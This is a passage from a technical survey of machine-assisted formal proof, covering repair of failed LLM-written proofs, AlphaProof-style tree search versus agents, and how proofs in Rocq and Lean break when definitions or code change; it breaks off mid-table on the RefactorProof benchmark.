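First and colleagues trained a second model to make such revisions. They had the first model write one proof for every theorem in its training set. Each failure became a training example, with the statement, the failed proof and the error message as input and the human proof as the target. The human proof may take a completely different route from the failed attempt, so the target is not a minimal correction.

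### Repair compared with another attempt

Each repair uses an attempt that could have gone to a fresh proof. When Baldur wrote one proof per theorem and then tried once to repair each failure, the repairs proved another 266 theorems, or 4.2% of the test set, but this took up to two attempts per theorem instead of one. With 16 attempts per theorem, fresh proofs alone solved 34.8% of the test set, while eight fresh proofs and eight repairs solved 36.3%.

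Repair therefore raised the share of theorems proved by about 1.5 percentage points, or some 95 theorems. First and colleagues also trained a repair model that saw the failed proof but not the error message, and it did no better than fresh attempts, so the small gain came from the error message. At the same budget, adding the preceding text from the file raised the share by 6.1 points. Isabelle's message usually concerns an error in the first few lines, so the repair model is trained on few later errors.

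In *Selene*, Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024) ran a similar test on 340 theorems from seL4, using GPT-4 without further training. GPT-4 proved about 70 of them at the first attempt. When it was asked to try again, the total rose to about 81 without the error message and about 91 with it, so roughly half of the apparent benefit of repair came from having a second try. Most of the repaired proofs were one line long, and the second try produced no new proofs for the 59 theorems whose human proofs had 7 to 20 lines.

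Newer models may benefit more from several rounds. In *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 model repaired a proof in 22 of 36 runs with one attempt and in 31 of 36 with up to four, although this comparison does not control for the extra attempts.

### Right outline, wrong details

Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, studied what goes wrong in such proofs. They asked GPT-3.5 for one Rocq proof of each of 579 theorems about distributed systems and sorted 520 failures by the first error:

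| First error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem doesn't fit the goal | 49.6% | using m = n to prove n = m |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | 15.2% | an invented lemma name |
| Rewrite finds nothing to replace | 11.7% | replacing b in a goal without b |
| Redundant introduction | 10.8% | giving an assumption a name already in use |
| Tactic used on the wrong kind of object | 8.5% | induction on something not defined inductively |
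| Misplaced bullet | 3.7% | starting the next case too early |
| Other | 0.6% | a command that abandons the proof |

GPT-3.5 often got the outline of a proof right, including when to use induction, but then made mistakes in the individual cases. Hammers usually can't do induction but are good at proving small goals. Lu and colleagues therefore built PALM, in which the language model writes the proof once and a program without a language model repairs it.

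PALM first tries simple fixes. It replaces an unknown name with similar ones, renames a duplicate assumption or corrects a bullet. If the model used a theorem wrongly, PALM passes that theorem to a tactic from CoqHammer, Rocq's hammer, and the tactic looks for a way to use it. If no fix works, PALM tries CoqHammer on the current goal. If that fails too, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries again from there.

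One of their examples is the theorem that a ≤ a × a for every integer a. This is GPT-3.5's proof, with the layout tidied and comments added:

```
intros. destruct a.
- reflexivity.          (* a = 0 *)
- induction p.          (* a > 0 *)
  + simpl. ring.        (* fails here *)
  + apply Z_le_dec.     (* never run *)
  + apply Z_le_refl.    (* never run *)
- apply Z.eq_le_incl.   (* a < 0 *)
```

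The first line splits the theorem into cases for zero, positive and negative numbers. The proof for zero works. In the positive case, `ring` fails because it only proves equations and the goal is an inequality. PALM tries CoqHammer on that goal, then undoes `simpl` and tries again, but both attempts fail. It then discards the whole induction and tries CoqHammer directly on the positive case, which works.

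In the negative case, Rocq accepts the model's tactic, but it replaces the goal a ≤ a × a with a = a × a, which is false for negative numbers. PALM undoes this step as well and ends up with:

```
intros. destruct a.
- reflexivity.
- chfcrush use: Zlt_le_succ, Pos2Z.is_pos,
    Z.le_mul_diag_r.
- hfcrush.
```

Only the split into three cases and the proof for zero remain from the original. CoqHammer proved the other two cases.

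On 10,842 theorems from other Rocq projects, GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7% and PALM proved 40.4%. Most of this gain came from undoing steps and calling CoqHammer. Without that part, PALM proved only 6.5%, whereas removing any one of the simple fixes lowered the rate by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. With a small Llama model that proved 0.1% of the theorems alone, PALM still proved 31.7%. The model's outline therefore probably mattered less than the error study suggests. PALM can undo nearly the whole script, and CoqHammer may be able to prove many of these theorems after a single introductory step.

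*IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) divides the work in a similar way but keeps the language model involved throughout. A DeepSeek model drafts a proof, Sledgehammer tries to prove each line that fails, and the remaining errors go back to the model. Jones and Knottenbelt applied this method to a model of Bitcoin's consensus protocol, whose verification takes 395 lines of proof. In the latest version, the language model also receives a history of the changes, including which steps are already fixed and should not be changed. This could help prevent the circular corrections that Paraskevopoulou observed, in which fixing one error introduced another.

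### Training a model to repair proofs

Baldur's repair model was trained on failed proofs from Baldur's own generation model. The 260,000 examples in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* are mostly correct proofs that were deliberately broken. Either a program replaced a theorem or tactic with a similar one, or a DeepSeek model rewrote one or more lines. Only versions that Lean rejected went into the dataset.

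Training on this data raised the repair rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 1.1% to 27.4%, with one attempt per proof. But the gains depended heavily on the kind of error, as the results for a larger model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, show:

| How the error arose | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem replaced | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Tactic replaced | 19.6% | 41.7% |
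| One line rewritten by a language model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines rewritten by a language model | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| All errors | 15.5% | 34.6% |

The model got much better at reversing mechanical replacements but no better at correcting another language model's mistakes, which are mostly what a repair model faces in practice. The last two kinds account for only 344 of the 1,835 test cases, so small changes there mean little, but a gain as large as those in the first two rows would have been visible.

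Another approach is to improve the diagnosis, since error messages show where a proof failed but often not why. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (2026) presents TopoVerus, a model that repairs proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Before writing a new proof, TopoVerus produces a counterexample, a concrete program state that illustrates the problem. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, using feedback from Verus on the repaired proofs. Other repair systems had a 64.3% higher success rate with its counterexamples than with ordinary written diagnoses.

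### AutoReal's explained proof steps

AutoReal, which Zhang and colleagues trained on about 200,000 explained proof steps from seL4, returns to writing the whole proof without help from Isabelle. To produce the explanations, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, each step and the proof state before and after it. They then trained the same model to write complete proofs with an explanation after every command. Because the model can't see the real proof state as it writes, it has to rely on its own explanations of what each command does to the goal.

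The model also receives definitions and lemmas relevant to the theorem. For example, one seL4 theorem concerns a function that looks up a list of capabilities. AutoReal received the function's definition and a lemma about going through a list, and used both in its proof.

This context is a considerable advantage, because Zhang and colleagues took it from the human proof of the same theorem. In everyday use, an engineer would have to select the right lemmas before a proof exists. On 105 of the seL4 theorems, they measured the effect of the context and the training separately:

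| Version of the model | Theorems proved, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1 |
| With context | 6 |
| With training on explained steps | 24 |
| With both | 57 |

The trained model proved more than twice as many theorems with the context as without it. AutoReal's results are therefore hard to compare with the 77.6% that He and colleagues achieved, because their search had to find the lemmas itself.

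In the full evaluation, AutoReal proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). It also proved 243 of 451 theorems (53.88%) from three projects about cryptography in Isabelle's archive. It had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, but most of its successes took far fewer:

| Attempts allowed | seL4 | Cryptography projects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.12% | 36.36% |
| 64 | 46.36% | 51.00% |
| 128 | 50.00% | 52.55% |
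| 256 | 51.67% | 53.88% |

### How far AutoReal improved on Selene

Zhang and colleagues compare this result with GPT-4's 27.06% on Selene, which matches the 92 theorems that GPT-4 proved there with five attempts at each theorem. With five attempts, AutoReal's rate is 37.12%, so its lead over GPT-4 shrinks from about 25 points to 10.

The studies also differ in their theorems and in the context they gave the model. Zhang, Lu and Duan left out proofs of more than 20 lines, and about 40% of their theorems had one-line proofs, which should have made their set easier. But GPT-4 did not receive the relevant lemmas in the run that produced the 27.06%. When they gave it the lemmas from the human proofs, its success rate with one attempt rose from 41.7% to 52.5% on the one-line proofs and from 7.7% to 14.4% on those with two to six lines. The context alone might therefore explain much of the remaining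 difference. AutoReal's clearest achievement is reaching this level with a model small enough for companies to run on their own computers, which matters to those that can't send their code to an outside provider.

### What a model loses without the proof state

In exchange for speed, AutoReal never gives the model the proof state. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) points out that this state is generally not evident from the script.

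This problem is more serious for procedural proofs than for declarative ones. A declarative proof states the intermediate facts, so a reader can follow the argument without running it. First and colleagues relied on this when they left the proof states out of Baldur's training data. A procedural proof, such as the `cap_swap` proof, is a list of tactics. Of the 5,464 seL4 proofs that Zhang, Lu and Duan collected, 5,419 are procedural. With five attempts, GPT-4 proved six of 38 theorems whose original proofs were declarative, but only one of the 59 whose original proofs were procedural and seven to 20 lines long, although most of the declarative proofs were about as long.

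AutoReal's explanations should help the model follow a long proof without seeing the state, but its results are weak evidence that the model can do this. Its 341 successful seL4 proofs contain 670 steps, or about two each, so there were few intermediate states to track. Going from 128 to 256 attempts also helped little, adding only 11 seL4 theorems, so most of the remaining failures were probably not due to bad luck.

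Zhang and colleagues checked the explanations in the successful proofs and found 94 wrong ones, 84 of them for `done`, the command that ends a proof. They also suggest that the explanations in a failed proof can help an engineer find the mistake, but their example doesn't support this well. A comment in the failed script describes the attempt as "marked as failed", information that a model without contact with Isabelle could not have had while writing.

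Current agents can write freely and still see the proof state. *ProofCoder* (2026) compares an agent that writes larger pieces of proof with one that writes a single tactic at a time. Their results differed by at most three lemmas in each of four settings, and the agent that wrote larger pieces did better in three of the settings. The step-by-step agent received the proof state after every tactic, while the other received it only after each piece and had to request the states in between. The agent that wrote larger pieces therefore made more explicit checks of the state, up to 34 times as many with GPT-6 Sol.

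## AlphaProof: using search to train the prover

Baldur, AutoReal and the seL4 search all use models trained on proofs written by people, which are in limited supply. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for Lean, produces its own training data. It searches for proofs of millions of problems, trains its language model on the proofs it finds, and searches again with the improved model. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. *Nature* published the method in November 2025. HyperTree Proof Search, which Meta researchers built in 2022, already had most of the same components.

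### Two kinds of branching

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate the method with a small theorem about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Their proof starts with induction on k. Suppose the model also suggests a less useful step, which swaps n + k for k + n. The tree then looks like this:

```
n + k ≤ m + k
|
|-- tactic: induction on k
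|     |-- goal 1: n + 0 ≤ m + 0
|     `-- goal 2: if n + k ≤ m + k,
|                 then n + (k+1) ≤ m + (k+1)
|
`-- tactic: swap the first sum
      `-- goal 3: k + n ≤ m + k
```

A goal branches into tactics, only one of which has to succeed, so if induction works, goal 3 no longer needs to be solved. Each tactic branches into goals that must all be solved, so solving goal 1 without goal 2 is not enough.

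AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search. It goes down the tree many times, each time choosing moves that have looked good or that it has rarely tried, and updates its estimates on the way back up. In a board game, the search can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but a prover has to prove every goal a tactic leaves. Lample and colleagues therefore changed the downward pass so that when the search picks a tactic, it continues into all of that tactic's goals. Solving every open goal at the bottom would then complete the proof.

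### Passing values up the tree

Two estimates guide the search. The language model gives each tactic t a probability P(t), and a second estimate, the critic, gives the chance that a goal can be proved. One of the rules that Lample and colleagues tried for choosing among tactics, called PUCT, picks the one with the highest

$$Q(t) + c \cdot P(t) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(t)}$$

where Q(t) is the average value the tactic has returned so far, N(t) the number of passes that have tried it, N the number of passes through this goal, and c a constant. The second term shrinks as a tactic uses up its chances.

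Suppose the model gives the swap a probability of 0.6 and induction 0.3, and c is 1. The first four passes tried the swap and returned 0.3 on average. Induction is untried, so its average counts as 0 in this example. The swap now scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 2/5 = 0.54 and induction scores 0 + 0.3 × 2/1 = 0.60, so the fifth pass tries induction.

Goal 1 is the assumption n ≤ m in another form, and a tactic closes it immediately, so its value is 1. For goal 2, a library lemma removes the +1 from both sides and leaves a new goal. The critic gives goal 2 the value 0.4. Both goals must be proved, so the search multiplies their values and passes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 up to the root. Induction now scores about 0.74 and the swap 0.57. The sixth pass follows induction again and reaches the new goal, n + k ≤ m + k, which is the induction hypothesis. The value of goal 2 becomes 1, so does the product, and the theorem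 is proved even though goal 3 is still open.

The product is the chance of proving all the goals if they are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. If one goal is hopeless, its value of 0 rightly gives the whole tactic a value of 0. But the product also penalises a tactic for leaving many easy goals. Five goals with a value of 0.8 each give 0.33, less than one goal with a value of 0.5. AlphaProof instead uses the value of the hardest goal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser. The five goals would then give 0.8. This avoids the penalty that PROMISE's score put on useful case splits.

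### Training on what the search finds

The critic and the tactic suggestions are both trained on the results of earlier searches. After a successful search, Lample and colleagues' program takes the shortest proof (for Lean, the one that runs fastest) and adds each of its goals, with the tactic that worked, to the training data. For the critic, it labels solved goals 1 and goals where every suggestion failed 0. It labels goals that it visited often but didn't settle with their current estimate, so even a failed search can provide training data for the critic. Other machines train the model on this data while the search continues, and the search regularly loads the new version. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and the proof assistant's checks determine the reward.

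The gains came from learning as well as from the extra attempts. On 160 mathematical identities, such as formulas for sin(4x), the system eventually proved 91.3%, while a model without this training never passed 36%, even with a similar number of attempts. The system had practised on those same identities, but it also improved on Metamath theorems it had never seen, from 61.2% to 72.4% with 32 attempts each. The results also depended on which proofs it learned from. In smaller runs on the identities, it proved 78.1% when trained on the shortest proof of every solved goal, but only 40.6% when trained on all the proofs found.

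All this took a lot of computation for its time. The longest Lean run used the equivalent of 1,620 days on one A100 graphics processor, and the resulting model proved 40.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. GPT-f had reached 36.6% after about 2,000 such days.

AlphaProof applied the idea to far more problems. Its network first learned to imitate human steps from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. But Mathlib is small for machine learning, and most mathematics problems exist only in ordinary language. A version of the language model Gemini therefore translated about a million problems into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the formal statements, and trained on each success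 to prepare for harder ones. It worked through millions of statements over several weeks before the Olympiad.

Searching for disproofs as well makes sense because a translation can lose a condition and turn a true theorem into a false one. This happens even in human-curated collections. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis, and their system disproved it. A mistranslated problem is still usable for training, since Lean can check a proof of the wrong statement just as well.

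### Practising on variants of one problem

When a contest problem was still too hard for the trained network, AlphaProof continued to learn during the contest. It generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs until it could solve the original. A variation might add an assumption or cover only a special case. Its proof doesn't settle the original problem, but it can teach the network which steps work in that area of mathematics.

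This kind of training at test time uses a lot of computing on one theorem. In an online discussion shortly after the contest (Rute and Josephson, 2024), Jason Rute argued that it might be worth it because training lets separate searches share what they find, which they normally can't do. Once a system spends hours or days on one problem, training could be more efficient than searching longer with a fixed model. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

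At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language for the systems, which took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia's (2025) press summary of the *Nature* article also mentions limitations on other forms of difficult problems.

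Two years later, this result is mainly of historical interest. In experiments by Moalla and colleagues, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in Lean without a tree search, at about $8 per problem.

### Agents against tree search in mathematics

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) observes that people widely believed in proof search, but that no systematic comparison with whole-proof generation was known. An early experiment in *LeanTree* (2025) separated the effect of writing one tactic at a time from the effect of seeing the proof state. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote one tactic at a time did worse on miniF2F than the same model writing whole proofs, but it did better when it also received the proof state after each tactic. The benefit thus came from seeing the state, which an agent can do without a search tree.

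Agents have since started to split theorems too. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes one, Hilbert. If Hilbert can't prove a theorem directly, it writes an outline that Lean accepts with the gaps left open. It then tries to fill each gap by proving a separate lemma, and splits the difficult lemmas again. The result is still a tree in which every subgoal needs a proof, but its steps are lemmas instead of single tactics.

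Comparing such systems fairly is difficult. *CAM-Bench* reports separate results for an agent and for 32 independent attempts, and warns that the two did not use equal amounts of text. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a basic agent with Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor that combines language models with AlphaProof, had resolved 44 of them, or 9%, at a similar cost. But Claude Opus 4.8 is also a different model, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of search. A more informative comparison, on 100 of the conjectures, found that a more complex agent did no better than the basic one.

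Moalla and colleagues tried to hold the model fixed and measure the cost. Their agent, h1, edits a single Lean file. After every edit it receives the errors and open goals, and it can search the library. If a final check rejects the proof, a model summarises what has worked and what has failed, and h1 continues from that summary. Some successful runs included more than a thousand summaries.

On 672 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, h1 solved 598 at $1.08 per problem. With the same model, Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents, solved 597 with four attempts at $1.47. The closest test of AlphaProof itself used five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, again with one model for all systems:

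| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt by h1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| Three attempts by Nexus's basic agent | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus, including AlphaProof | 76% | $317 |

The selection of problems favours h1 somewhat, because Moalla and colleagues started with six and kept the five that every system had solved at least once. The full Nexus system also solved the sixth, Erdős problem 125, while all 16 of h1's attempts timed out in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Nexus, had similarly found that a basic agent could repeat the full system's successes on Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

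*LEVER* (2026) suggests the opposite. It searches over a graph with the two kinds of branching described above, and it solved more problems than an agent that uses the same model but keeps the whole proof in one conversation. This held at almost every budget from 25 cents to $3 per problem. The choice of agent could explain the conflict. Moalla and colleagues gave two simple agents the same model and a $20 limit on 100 Putnam problems. h1 solved 69, while the other agent, which rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, solved 18. Beating one agent is therefore weak evidence against agents in general, and LEVER's result at $3 doesn't show what would happen in runs that cost 50 times as much.

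For competition problems, the evidence favours a good agent over a complicated search, with exceptions among the hardest problems. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, combines the two by running a Monte Carlo search in which each step can be a whole lemma. These experiments only test search during proving, so they don't show whether it is still a good way to produce training data, which AlphaProof also used it for.

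### The same comparison for software

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis by Leo Yao at MIT, directly compares systems on software. In each of its 423 tasks, a model receives a specification and has to write the program and its proof in Lean. Each system could call the model up to 50 times per task.

Yao built two kinds of tree search on top of the agent. In both, a parent model directs other copies of the model, called subagents. In one design, the parent chooses a partial proof, and new subagents try to extend it. In the other, it chooses an earlier subagent's complete history, with all its lemma searches and error messages, and either continues it or branches off in a new direction. The hardest 62 tasks, on arithmetic with large numbers, show the differences most clearly. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

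| Tasks and model calls | Plain agent | Search over partial proofs | Search over histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 hardest, 20 calls | 32.3% | 19.4% | 35.5% |
| 62 hardest, 30 calls | 67.7% | 22.6% | 51.6% |
| 62 hardest, 50 calls | 87.1% | 32.3% | 72.6% |
| All 423, 50 calls | 95.0% | 67.8% | 88.2% |

A partial proof apparently leaves out much of what a prover has learned. Subagents that started from a partial proof spent most of their turns looking up lemmas again and submitted only about one proof each. In the first version of the history search, new subagents also started without the earlier history, and the system solved 81.8% of all tasks. Letting new subagents branch from an existing history raised the solve rate to 88.2%.

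The history search was slightly ahead of the plain agent after 20 calls and clearly behind after 50. Yao suggests that the parent finds a promising approach sooner but interrupts the long series of corrections that the hardest tasks need. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent and the history search finished close together, at 57.0% and 54.8%. Methods that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of text, but with GPT-5.4 these two used about the same amount on the hardest tasks.

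This agrees with Moalla and colleagues' findings that an uninterrupted agent with library search and error messages is hard to beat and keeps improving as its budget grows. But the tasks are small, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them. Its training data may also have included some of them, as Yao acknowledges, although this would probably help all three systems.

None of these comparisons covers a large existing project, where proofs depend on hundreds of local definitions and lemmas, and the seL4 experiments of He and colleagues didn't include a current agent. h1 works on one file, and Moalla and colleagues say larger developments need ways to manage dependencies between files and share results among agents. Their longest accepted proof had 7,124 lines. By contrast, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof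 Code wrote over three million lines of Lean about the messaging app Signal.

The comparisons also do not test AlphaProof's training methods on software. Its training needed about a million problems that people had already stated, and comparable program specifications are probably much scarcer. Practising on variants might suit software better, since a team could weaken a specification or shorten a loop to get easier versions of the theorem it needs. But an easier version can leave out the interaction that makes the original hard, such as another part of the seL4 kernel damaging a queue.

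## How proofs break when code or definitions change

People who maintain verified software have to deal with proofs that stop checking when someone changes the code, a definition or a library. Critics of program verification argued in 1977 that there was no reason a modified program should be easier to verify than the original, as Ringer (2021) recounts in *Proof Repair*. For the seL4 team, the effort of re-verifying after a change depended largely on whether the change broke key invariants.

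Ringer and a colleague also recorded a month of work by eight intermediate and expert Rocq users. When a change broke a proof, these users changed something above the proof, such as a specification, 75% of the time. One expert changed how three hypotheses of a lemma passed their arguments and made similar edits to ten other definitions and lemmas. This broke five lemmas, and the expert gave up on the proofs of four. Eight people are a small sample, but the 75% figure suggests that a test that supplies a broken proof and doesn't let the theorem change leaves out much of the work of proof repair.

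### Swapping two lines of a definition

Rocq defines a list as either empty (`nil`) or an element placed in front of another list (`cons`):

```
Inductive list (T : Type) : Type :=
| nil : list T
| cons : T -> list T -> list T.
```

Suppose a maintainer swaps the last two lines, so that `cons` comes first. Lists still behave exactly as before. Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, show what this does to a theorem from Rocq's standard library. It states that joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order, or rev (x ++ y) = rev y ++ rev x. This is the original proof, with the comments changed:

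```
induction x as [| a l IHl].
(* x empty *)
induction y as [| a l IHl].
  (* y empty *)
  simpl. auto.
  (* y not empty *)
  simpl. rewrite app_nil_r; auto.
(* x not empty *)
intro y. simpl. rewrite (IHl y).
rewrite app_assoc; trivial.
```

The brackets in the first line contain names for each case, separated by a bar. The empty list has no parts, so it gets no names. A non-empty list gets `a` for its first element, `l` for the rest and `IHl` for the induction hypothesis. `induction` produces the cases in the order of the definition, so after the swap the non-empty case comes first and gets no names, while the three names go to the empty list. The later lines no longer match their goals either. For example, `rewrite (IHl y)` now runs in the empty-list case, which has no induction hypothesis.

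The mended proof contains the same tactics in a different order:

```
induction x as [a l IHl|].
(* x not empty *)
intro y. simpl. rewrite (IHl y).
rewrite app_assoc; trivial.
(* x empty *)
induction y as [a l IHl|].
  (* y not empty *)
  simpl. rewrite app_nil_r; auto.
  (* y empty *)
  simpl. auto.
```

Ringer and colleagues count 720 possible orders for the old script's six groups of tactics, but a program that only reordered the script would not find this repair, because the bar inside the brackets also has to move.

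Kaliszyk, Le and Rizkallah point out in *Towards Mining Robust Coq Proof Patterns* that in tactic scripts generally, a small mismatch in one step can force changes to everything after it, and it is hard to tell which tactics belonged to which goal. They recommend stating intermediate facts as separate lemmas. They also mention a formalisation that one of them wrote about 15 years earlier directly as proof terms, without tactics. It has worked in several versions of Rocq with no maintenance, though this is only one example.

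### From refactorings to new library versions

Swapping the constructors is a refactoring, a change that reorganises code without altering what it does. The theorem stays true, so only the script needs work. Ringer illustrates two more substantial changes with a function called `zip`, which pairs up the elements of two lists and drops any left over, so [1, 2, 3] and [a, b] give [(1, a), (2, b)]. One theorem about `zip` states that two lists of equal length give a result of that same length.

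Suppose someone changes `zip` so that it returns an empty list whenever its two input lists differ in length. The theorem is still true because it only concerns lists of equal length, but the old proof doesn't handle the length comparison that `zip` now makes first. Ringer's repaired proof splits on the result of that comparison, rules out the case of unequal lengths, and then continues much as before.

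The specification can also change while the code stays the same. A stronger theorem about the original `zip` covers lists of any length:

$$\text{length}(\text{zip}\;x\;y) = \min(\text{length}\;x,\ \text{length}\;y)$$

If a theorem that gives a single length is replaced by a stronger one that gives the minimum of two lengths, a lemma that relied on the old theorem breaks because its proof doesn't handle the minimum. The maintainer can add a step showing that the minimum of two equal numbers is that number, or strengthen the lemma in the same way. Strengthening the lemma may break other proofs that use it. Weakening a specification makes it easier to prove, but any proof that needed the missing part will fail and may be impossible to repair.

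A new version of the library or proof assistant can break proofs even when nobody has changed the project. According to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), contributors to Lean's library Mathlib very often generalise and reorganise existing code. When they only rename something, Lean can keep the old name for a while and warn users to switch. Language models also have trouble with new releases. *Lean Refactor* (2026) found that the training data of recent models ended before the latest Mathlib releases, so the models had never seen the newer names.

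*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI, reports how many projects broke during upgrades to an archive of Lean projects that AI agents maintain. One upgrade broke 100 of 143 projects. Another, to the test release of a new Lean version, broke only 3 of 148, but the next, from that test release to the final release, broke 97 of 191. Version numbers were therefore a poor guide to the damage. These are counts of projects with at least one error, so they don't show how much work each repair took.

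### Learning from one repaired proof

Before large language models, researchers had built tools that use the change to repair proofs. PUMPKIN PATCH, a 2018 extension for Rocq, starts from a proof that a person has repaired. Suppose a maintainer strengthens a lemma's conclusion from a ≤ c + 1 to a ≤ c. Other proofs still need a ≤ c + 1, which the new lemma does not give directly.

After the user repairs one of these proofs by hand, PUMPKIN PATCH compares the old and new proof terms, isolates the difference and generalises it into a reusable patch. Here the patch would be a function that turns any proof of a ≤ c into a proof of a ≤ c + 1. The user can then replace the old lemma in each of the other proofs with the new lemma and the patch.

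A companion tool looks for patches in a project's Git history, but according to the documentation of *PUMPKIN PATCH*, users have to apply each patch by hand or add it to a list of hints that Rocq tries automatically. PUMPKIN PATCH has very limited support by default for proofs that use pattern matching or recursive definitions. By Ringer's own assessment, the case studies showed only that the tool could have helped in hindsight, with a few changes to small proofs in a fixed style.

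### Carrying proofs over to a new data type

PUMPKIN Pi, a later tool in the same family, handles changes to data types and needs no example. It requires the old and new types to be equivalent, which means that there are functions in both directions that undo each other. For the two versions of the list type, each function rebuilds a list from one version in the other. The user enters a single command:

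```
Repair Old.list New.list in rev_app_distr.
```

PUMPKIN Pi first works out a configuration, which pairs the constructors and induction principle of the old type with their counterparts in the new type. It then goes through the old proof term and replaces everything that belongs to the old type with its counterpart. This is much easier in a proof term than in a script, because in the term an induction over lists is a function with a separate argument for each case, so the program can exchange the two arguments. A decompiler then turns the new term back into tactics that people can maintain.

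Rocq checks the new term like any other. The suggested script is less reliable and may need editing, but if it fails, users can use the term instead. Ringer and colleagues repaired the standard library's entire list module with one command.

The two types can differ much more than this. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2027) uses the theorem n + 0 = n as an example. Suppose a library switches from the natural numbers 0, S 0, S (S 0) and so on to a more efficient binary representation. The maintainers could keep the old proof and convert every binary number back first, but then the library would always depend on the old type. PUMPKIN Pi instead produces a proof directly about binary numbers. Since these have no successor constructor, the configuration pairs S with an ordinary function that adds one. It must also supply a lemma for S k + m = S (k + m),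 which holds by computation for the old numbers but not for the new ones.

Plante and colleagues also explain why the method works by proving that a configuration is an algebra isomorphism, a reversible map between two types that respects their constructors. They show that some of the information PUMPKIN Pi required is redundant. The method also doesn't need univalence, a principle under which equivalent types count as equal. Lean's logic is incompatible with univalence, so this removes an apparent obstacle to a Lean version. The theory extends to coinductive types, which describe potentially infinite data such as streams. The earlier *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) covers types in which several representations can stand for the same value. Plante and colleagues do not study how a tool should rewrite proof terms, so someone still has to build the tools for Lean and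 for infinite data.

PUMPKIN Pi's practical benefits varied across the eight case studies by Ringer and colleagues. An engineer at the company Galois used it while verifying an implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, mostly to turn machine-generated tuples into records with named fields. The engineer reported that learning the tool was eventually worth the time. The tool did worse on a change taken from the study of Rocq users, where someone had swapped two constructors of a small programming language and added a third. PUMPKIN Pi repaired the proofs after the swap, but the original tactics would have worked anyway. Using the tool to add the constructor took at least as long as doing it by hand, and the resulting terms were inefficient.

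### When the old theorem is false

PUMPKIN Pi proves the old theorem again for a new type. This doesn't help if a change in a function's behaviour has made the theorem false. For example, the two changes to `zip` are each harmless alone but conflict when combined. Given [1, 2] and [a], the new `zip` returns an empty list, but the stronger specification requires a list of length 1.

No tool can repair the proof of a false theorem. A counterexample search, like the one in He and colleagues' system for seL4, could quickly show that the theorem is false, but someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

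When new behaviour is added, the old theorem can still be true but no longer cover every case. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, for example, programs could now create pointers from older objects to younger ones, which the original proof had not allowed for. A theorem's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a small edit in Mathlib that changed one definition and, as a result, the meaning of 26 theorem statements.

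### Rechecking AI-written proofs after a refactoring

Even refactorings that preserve behaviour can break most proofs. Aravind Mandiga and Guoming Li measured this in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* Their benchmark, RefactorProof, is based on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean with formal specifications. A script rewrote each program in up to five ways, and Mandiga and Li kept a variant only if Lean could prove, in a separate file, that the old and new programs give the same result for every input. This produced 458 variants from 185 tasks. They then rechecked the original proof against each variant, without changing the proof or the specification.

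The proofs came from three models that specialise in Lean, with five attempts per task, and from people. The models found valid proofs for only 26 to 31 of the 189 tasks, and VERINA's authors had written proofs for 46. The table gives the percentage of these proofs that still checked after each kind of change:

| Change to the program | Human proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
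|---|---|---|---|---|
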